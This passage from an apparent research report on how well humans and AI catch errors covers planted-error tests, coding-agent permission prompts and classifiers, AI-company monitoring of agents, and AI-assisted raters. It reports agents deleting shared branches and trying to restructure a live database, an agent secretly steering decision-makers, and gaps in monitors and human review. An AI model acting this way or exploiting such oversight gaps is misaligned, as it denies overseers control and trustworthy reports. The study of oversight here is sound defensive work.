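| 400 | ±4 points | 20,000 |
| 1,600 | ±2 points | 80,000 |

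A caseworker who reviews 50 cases a day would need 100 working days to see 100 planted errors. Most organisations will therefore learn more about their team than about any one person. If 20 reviewers each see 20 planted errors, the margin of error is about 4 points for the team but about 18 for each reviewer, far too wide to decide whom to retrain. The formula also accounts only for chance variation. Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be too high if the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones.

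### AI reviewers checking AI drafts

Organisations increasingly use one AI to check another's work, and researchers have begun to test these AI reviewers with planted errors too. The results vary widely. The best of Litvak's systems found 71 of 100 errors and the worst found 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the three strongest set-ups caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. Two reviewers built on freely downloadable models and tuned for machine learning papers caught less than 3% of all errors, even in that field.

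Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, ran a much smaller test that separates detecting an error from correcting it. She gave the free version of ChatGPT a correct set of chemistry lab results and five altered versions. It detected three of the five errors when she asked it to evaluate the results, and the other two after she added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. For one of those two, it identified a mistake in the units but kept a conclusion that no longer held once the units were right. A test that scored only detection would have counted that response as a success. ChatGPT also raised speculative doubts about the correct version, though it still calculated the right result.

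Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested how an AI reviewer's effort depends on what it is told about the work. One Claude model checked financial briefs drafted by a smaller one. Each brief contained nine figures from three companies' accounts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up any line of the accounts. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. With those values, checking all nine figures is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

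The reviewer's behaviour largely followed that calculation. When Lijo truthfully said that 2% of drafts had errors, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. When he truthfully gave a rate of 10% or more, it checked every figure and missed no errors. He then gave it 40 drafts, 12 of which had an error, but said the error rate was 3%. It looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews and caught only three of the 12 errors. When he gave it the true rate of 30% for the same drafts, it caught all 12.

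Lijo repeated the test with the same false figure but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This barely helped. The reviewer still missed seven errors, and in 26 of the 40 reviews it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so all the misses came from not looking up those lines.

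This experiment shows that an AI reviewer's catch rate can fall from 100% to 25% because of one number in its instructions. An organisation should therefore test an AI reviewer with exactly the instructions it uses in real work, and test it again whenever those instructions change. The experiment was small and used one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

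Across tests that limited the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which Lijo had used another company's figure, and 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds. The copied figure appeared twice in the same brief, which made it easier to spot, as an odd angle does for a planted bomb. Lijo had also planned to compare the planted errors with the drafting model's own, but the model made none in 140 briefs. When a drafter is that accurate, planting errors may be the only practical way to measure the reviewer, but there are too few real errors to show whether the planted ones are realistic.

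## Approving the actions of coding agents: from permission prompts to review inside AI companies

A programmer who works with an AI coding agent can get dozens or even hundreds of requests a day to approve its actions. The most direct evidence on how well people handle these requests is *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes one of the most widely used agents. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the requests, about one in seven testers refused it, while an automated check blocked nearly nine in ten such commands. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Inside AI companies, safety staff read a tiny share of what agents do, and no company has published a test of how many problems they catch.

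### What a coding agent asks permission for

A coding agent is a language model that can change files and run commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files without approval. In manual mode, it prompts the programmer to approve or refuse before it edits a file or runs a command.

Most of a coding agent's permission requests are for routine steps, but a few are for steps that could do lasting damage. Anthropic has logged internal incidents in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another tried to restructure a live database. A programmer who checks only the finished code would not notice such damage, because it happens outside the code.

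Some commands are wrong only because they don't match what the user meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server. Only the user could know whether she meant those branches or just the copies on her own machine.

In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, decides in the user's place whether to block each action the agent proposes. It reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Edits inside the project skip this check because the user can review and undo them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

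### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users click through without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

As with VioGén, the approval rate alone can't show whether human review catches errors or only approves them. It also leaves out the many actions that users have chosen not to review. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and about half of command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that approve some commands in advance.

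The gap between 3% and 39% is also smaller than it looks, because one plan covers a whole task and a task can produce dozens of prompts. If users reject each prompt independently with a 3% chance, they have a 39% chance of rejecting at least one of 16 (1 − 0.97^16). Users may therefore object to something about as often per task whether they review prompts or plans. Many rejected plans probably contain nothing dangerous, since rejecting a plan is a natural way to ask for changes.

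Even so, plans may be easier to review well, because they are in ordinary language and the user knows what she wants from the task. Problems with plans are common enough that she has reason to keep looking for them. A single command, by contrast, may not contain the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

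Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
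| The same facts, plus a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. With either display, reviewers approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

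Reviewers who saw more detail also refused more safe requests. If refusing a safe request is as bad as approving an unsafe one, the fullest display is better than the short description only when more than about 16% of requests are unsafe, a far higher rate than in ordinary work. But a mistaken refusal usually leads only to a retry, while a leaked file can't be recalled. If approving an unsafe request is 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

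Users can also set general rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

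The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. These participants saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so fewer prompts did not by themselves make people more careful. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the reason this group blocked less is unclear.

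Reviewing a plan cannot catch mistakes an agent makes after the user has approved it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, which favours early review. But only 37 of the errors occurred while agents were setting up or planning the work, so most of the failures would probably have happened even with perfect review of every plan. An AI model traced the errors and rated its confidence in most of its labels as only medium.

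### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

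| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If either a person's refusal or the classifier's block had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer nearly 1.8 million prompts to stop one dangerous command that the classifier missed.

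The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 that it missed. If they had caught the same share of both, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Chance would rarely produce a shortfall that large. Perhaps both missed commands that looked less dangerous. A second check adds less when it fails on the same cases as the first, and the covariance in Ghanem's formula represents this overlap. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, though, so the 116 misses could all come from a handful of commands.

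Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the decline, and so could the prevalence effect, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has little reason to expect a dangerous one. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Unless Anthropic assigned the number of earlier prompts at random, some of the decline may come from hasty testers, who get through more prompts.

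Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue and building in deliberate pauses. Their position paper presents no new data. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session, so keeping reviewers fresh would have prevented only a small share of the misses. Pauses might help more if they made people read commands they would otherwise approve unread.

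### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers were working in a temporary environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a destructive command may not have seemed worth worrying about. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

People have done much better in other set-ups. Yan's totals imply that participants who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach. More than a third of the actions in that study were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and they made only 18 decisions. The testers' 13.6% therefore measures how well people catch rare dangers in a long series of prompts, not how well they can judge an agent's actions in general.

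The classifier's 89% may overstate how well it does in real work. Anthropic chose the planted commands and also wrote the classifier's rules, and a clearly dangerous command can be judged without knowing much about the user's intentions. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

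The user's review should add most in these cases because she knows what she agreed to. Employees had themselves refused some of the 52 actions, which shows that people do stop unwanted actions in ordinary work. Testers had little chance to use this kind of knowledge on the planted commands.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier separately by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The test behind the 7% figure included examples that Anthropic had used to make the improvements, but in a set that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier also caught about half of the actions that the earlier version had missed.

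The experiment with testers planted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false refusals. In the earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions (0.4%). Each wrong block usually requires only a retry.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

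This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. It also covers only flagged sessions, and the two modes may be flagged at different rates. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the percentages would imply about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and seven in auto mode, making auto mode's rate the higher one.

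Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But the classifier did better than the testers on obvious dangers by too wide a margin for any plausible bias in the choice of commands to explain the whole gap.

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on, even though people caught so little in its experiment. A programmer who reviews a few such changes a week, and knows that each could cause an outage, probably catches more than a tester on her fiftieth prompt, though the experiment doesn't show how much more.

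### What developers read and what they take on trust

Independent studies from 2026 suggest that the testers' habits are common among working programmers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. Some look at only one part of the request, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

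About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Being selective is sensible, but it works only if the reviewer notices that a request is unusual. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described his approach as "I'm not going to read anything."

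Refusing a command also reveals little about what the reviewer objects to. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object to that one file or to any step that needs her password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Users can already do this by rejecting a plan, which may be another reason they reject plans more readily.

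Developers who carefully check a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agent's code.

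Developers who knew about the risks did not review more carefully either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and tire of answering more prompts. Like the doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, these developers knew that the system could be wrong, but not necessarily when it was. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code reported closer review of several risky types of action. Having something specific to inspect may help more than a general warning, though the survey can't show that inspecting the comparison caused the closer review.

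All these figures are self-reported, and people probably overstate their care. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* were unusually frank about their shortcuts. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the developers worked for the same company. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards, and relied on four assumptions to save time:

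- The agent did what its plan said.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the output or the agent's summary will reveal any serious problem.
- The agent can be trusted on subjects the developer doesn't know.

Each assumption is reasonable much of the time, but each fails in the cases where review matters. Reading a plan cannot reveal a mistake the agent later makes while carrying it out. Tests catch only what someone thought to test, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants left in place most of the defects that automatic checks did not reveal. The last assumption leads developers to do the least checking in the areas they know least about. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted that he was not qualified to judge the language.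 Another gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake, like the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Better displays might replace some of these shortcuts, but a display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed a task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one that the agent had recorded as met. Twelve people used this display and an ordinary one to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary one.

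The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the entire difference came from accepting two more right answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The ticks may have contributed, because reviewers saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The experiment was very small, but it gives a reason not to judge a review tool by how confident its users feel.

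### How much agent activity do people review at AI companies?

AI companies use coding agents on a far larger scale than most of their customers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work that month, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results.

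Human review slows this work down. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without the waiting, a session would finish in about a fifth of the time. A company competing on speed therefore has a strong reason to cut back on review, even if it doubts that the automated checks are as good.

Automated checks already do most of the reviewing. Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's own staff, and separate monitoring systems scan transcripts of agents' work for signs of harmful behaviour. Dedicated safety reviewers read a small selection of what these systems flag. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches these reviewers.

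Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. The company reports that this is one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 million and 100 million. People review about 50 of them, which is between one in two million and one in a million, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to human review. The headline estimate of 0.01% is the upper end of OpenAI's range.

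These are rough estimates from voluntary disclosures, and the Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform. They also leave out engineers who read an agent's code before using it or stop an agent that is going wrong. According to the report's summary, people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, but the calculation supports this only for dedicated safety review.

A small share is not necessarily a bad sign. If the monitors reliably picked out the 50 worst transcripts each week, reading those could be worth more than reading a million at random. What matters is how many serious problems get through. For a problem that only this process could catch, the chance that a person catches it is:

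chance the monitor flags it × chance the filter passes it on × chance the reviewer recognises it

If the three chances are 90%, 50% and 80%, people catch 36% of the problems, even though no single step looks terrible. The middle step may be the weakest at Anthropic, where people read only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, after automated filtering and summarising. If 1% of the flags were real problems, there would be 1,000 real problems a week, and people who read 50 transcripts a week could see at most 5% of them.

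### Testing the people behind the monitors

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws, such as a harmful code change, throughout their agents' work and report the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. They note that US regulators already require similar tests in airport screening and in medical laboratories, which must test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

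Apollo has run tests of this kind on the automated checks at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who follow those checks. Anthropic has said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries or of the human review that follows them. OpenAI says it has yet to set standards for how reliable its reviewers must be. Apollo has an interest in more outside testing because it does such testing itself, but the companies' own statements support the finding.

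A single test of the whole process with planted flaws would not show which step had failed. If 60 of 100 flaws got through, the monitors might have missed all 60, or the reviewers might have read and dismissed many of them. A company would need to record how far each flaw got and put some flaws directly in front of the reviewers. If the reviewers read 50 transcripts a week, planting flaws in five of them would produce 100 results in 20 weeks and take little of the reviewers' time.

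Catching a problem helps only if someone acts in time, so Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the delay between an agent's action and the repair. In one incident disclosed by OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of flags could cause much longer delays. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need nearly two years to read 5,000, although a company would presumably bring in more people in an emergency.

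The report applies the same test to the largest decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. People still make these decisions, but they increasingly rely on agents' work and recommendations. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway. The researchers suggest that companies occasionally give decision-makers a deliberately flawed proposal and report how often they reject it. Such decisions are few, so the results would build up slowly, but executives who approved a flawed proposal would learn that they had missed a flaw, which they couldn't learn from their record of approvals alone.

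## Raters helped by an AI: which help improves error-catching

AI companies also pay people, known as raters, to judge a model's answers. In a common training method, raters score or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the main model towards answers that would be rated highly. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of error, training can reward the model for making it. Unlike an error missed by an insurer's doctor, which harms one patient, an error that raters miss can appear in answers to millions of users.

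Companies also need ratings to test their models, and a test score means little if the ratings it relies on are wrong. AI models now do much of the rating, but companies still use people's judgements to train and check these AI raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives three more reasons to keep people involved: AI raters have weaknesses that people may not share, they can't settle what people want in a new situation, and a future AI rater might deliberately give false ratings.

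A company can combine people and AI by routing, which means sending some items to people and leaving the rest to the AI, usually according to the AI's confidence. It can also have an AI help people before they decide. Many companies could do both, and experiments suggest that routing changes which kind of help is worth giving.

### Sending the least certain answers to people

Jain's team at Google DeepMind tested both methods on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

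The researchers' AI rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict. They also recruited 475 people online, without selecting for fact-checking skill, to judge the same sentences.

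The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences and the average person about 75.1%. Each sentence had five or six human ratings on average, and the majority of these was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.) But the AI did much worse when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it scored 60.5% and the human majority 71.3%. If people decide those sentences and the AI decides the rest, the improvement over the AI alone is:

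gain from routing = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

The gain from routing here is 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%), or about 1.6 points. This raised the total from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the result on, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is. But a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

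Routing by confidence sends people only the sentences the AI is unsure about, so they never see its confident mistakes. The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. Nobody would review the other 125, so even perfect human judgment of the uncertain sentences could not have raised overall accuracy above 93.5%.

### Quotations without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which help works by splitting raters into ten groups of about 72 people. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and the tenth worked unaided. The AI was wrong on nearly 40% of the 280 uncertain sentences, so its advice could easily mislead raters.

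| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasons and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The middle column shows the catch rate. The paper doesn't state the 45%, but it follows from the other figures. Raters who saw the AI's reasons and verdict agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong, so they gained little overall. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Even when the AI reached the wrong verdict, some of the material it had found may have been sound.

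Showing the AI's confidence as well did not prevent over-reliance, nor did repeated on-screen warnings that the help could be misleading. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasons also lowered the catch rate. A verdict alone seemed to lower it too, but the drop could be due to chance. Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference, so the AI's selection of relevant passages seems to have mattered.

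The evidence that verdicts with reasons cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, and only the quotations improved overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, at least one would still produce a result this extreme, in either direction, up to about a fifth of the time. The group with quotations also did not do significantly better than the group that saw everything.

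The researchers offered some raters a bonus of an hour's pay if they got at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided raters caught more of the AI's errors (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasons and verdict still over-relied on it. Every kind of help also made raters slower.

The researchers then collected more ratings with the quotations on screen to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, 24 percentage points above the AI. Sending those sentences to these raters gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

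Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing to unaided raters gave 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for raters with quotations, so the quotations no longer made a real difference. Showing raters the full output with its confidence score lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

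Better raters may also have been more likely to return, which would look like learning. Either way, a company that tests a form of help on new raters can't assume it will still help experienced ones.

### When confidence doesn't reveal the errors

Routing did less well on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it on 952 questions, some about long stories or graduate-level science and others about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.9%, and the raters' majority answer scored 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that could be due to chance. Raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78%.

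In an October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. The 3,957 items came from eight collections, and raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI's message was deceptive. The majority answer of three unaided raters scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%, but the raters and the model were often right on different items.

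| Share of all items | Raters right | Raters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Perfect routing would fail only on the 22.0% of items that both got wrong, which is why its ceiling is 78.0%.

A real routing rule can't be based on which side is right. Choosing by coin toss on the 28.2% of items where exactly one side was right would be correct half the time, giving an overall accuracy of 63.9%, slightly worse than always trusting Sonnet. To beat Sonnet, a rule has to pick the right side on more than 55% of those items.

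The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, model, form of help and confidence measure. On average, routing did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources, even though they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. The comparison is demanding because a company would have to know in advance whether people or the model were better at each task. One simple rule did improve on Sonnet alone over all the test questions. It used the answer from whichever side's answers agreed more with each other, the three raters' or Sonnet's five attempts, and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1%.

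The main difficulty is that confidence only weakly predicts correctness. If you pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For agreement among the raters, the figure is 64%. Rescaling the scores so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time doesn't solve this, because it barely changes which answers rank lowest.

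Models can also be consistently wrong. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, raters were right but Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on their three sets of deception transcripts. Routing by confidence therefore works worst on some of the tasks where safety staff would most want a second opinion.

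Another approach is to assign each question to a person or the AI according to its type. Xu's team noticed that people did better at checking facts they could find with a single search and at spotting social manipulation, while the model did better on chains of facts and technical sabotage. Shi's team gave a language model rules based on these patterns and had it decide whether a person or the AI should answer each new question. This method scored about one point below the AI alone on average, a difference that could be chance. The patterns from one set of tasks evidently didn't carry over to another.

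### Candidate answers and subtasks

Shi's team also tested two forms of help. In one, Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The rater could edit the model's subtask answers and reviewed the final answer to the question.

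| | Right overall | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because raters with candidate answers did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet got 347 wrong. Unaided raters were right on about 127 of those, and raters with candidate answers were right on about 71, which is 56 fewer corrections, or nearly half. On the other 653 items, raters with candidate answers got about 48 more right. That gain doesn't help a company that already has Sonnet's answers, because it needs raters to correct the wrong ones.

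When Sonnet ranked a wrong candidate answer first and another candidate was right, raters rarely chose the right one. In one set of deception tasks, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer in these cases did so, although they couldn't see Sonnet's ranking. In one case, an assistant told a user which trend in eating disorders applied to them, implying that the user was male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's first-ranked answer was that the assistant had been truthful, and two of the three raters with candidate answers agreed.

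Subtasks were meant to direct people's effort to the parts that were hard for the model, but there was often nothing left for people to do. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly read through its answers.

The effects also varied a lot by task. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on a fact-finding task, where the assistant couldn't search the web. For plans that a robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

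These comparisons are only observational, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Each form of help also came from a different model, so any difference in results could be due to the help, the model, or both. "Wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when it worked alone, which wasn't always the advice a rater saw.

Small differences in procedure can also distort such comparisons. The researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings on one task because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from the subtask group, whose screen limited what they could type. Fixing this removed most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that task.

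Using a rule to choose between the model's answer and an individual rater's left some of the losses from AI help in place. The rule already took the model's answer on 60–70% of items, so most of the gains from help on items the model got right disappeared. On items Sonnet got wrong, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate when raters saw candidate answers than when they worked unaided. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

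Xu's team had earlier tested similar help on the 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Individual raters who saw the model's two most likely answers were right 38.3% of the time, up from 28.4% without help and about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Most of the improvement came on questions the model got right, where raters' accuracy rose 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Unlike the help in Shi's study, this help didn't reduce how often raters corrected the model's errors, but it didn't clearly increase it either.

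With subtasks, individual accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below the unaided figure. Subtasks seemed to help when a question split naturally into parts, as with the 16 questions about long texts, where the majority got 10 right instead of 6. On the 17 transcripts that might contain deception, unaided majorities judged 9 correctly and majorities with subtasks judged none correctly. GPT-5-mini had split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and included no subtask on whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. It then assembled the final answer itself. Because there were so few questions of each kind, the gains are less certain than the reason for the failure.

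### Quotations linked to the court file

An AI tool for checking debt cases improved accuracy and speed. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the debtor doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company, which is called a default judgment. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are often the only people checking the company's paperwork. They spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen requirements.

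In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10% the amount should have been lower, and 32% contained errors that the company suing should have corrected first. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

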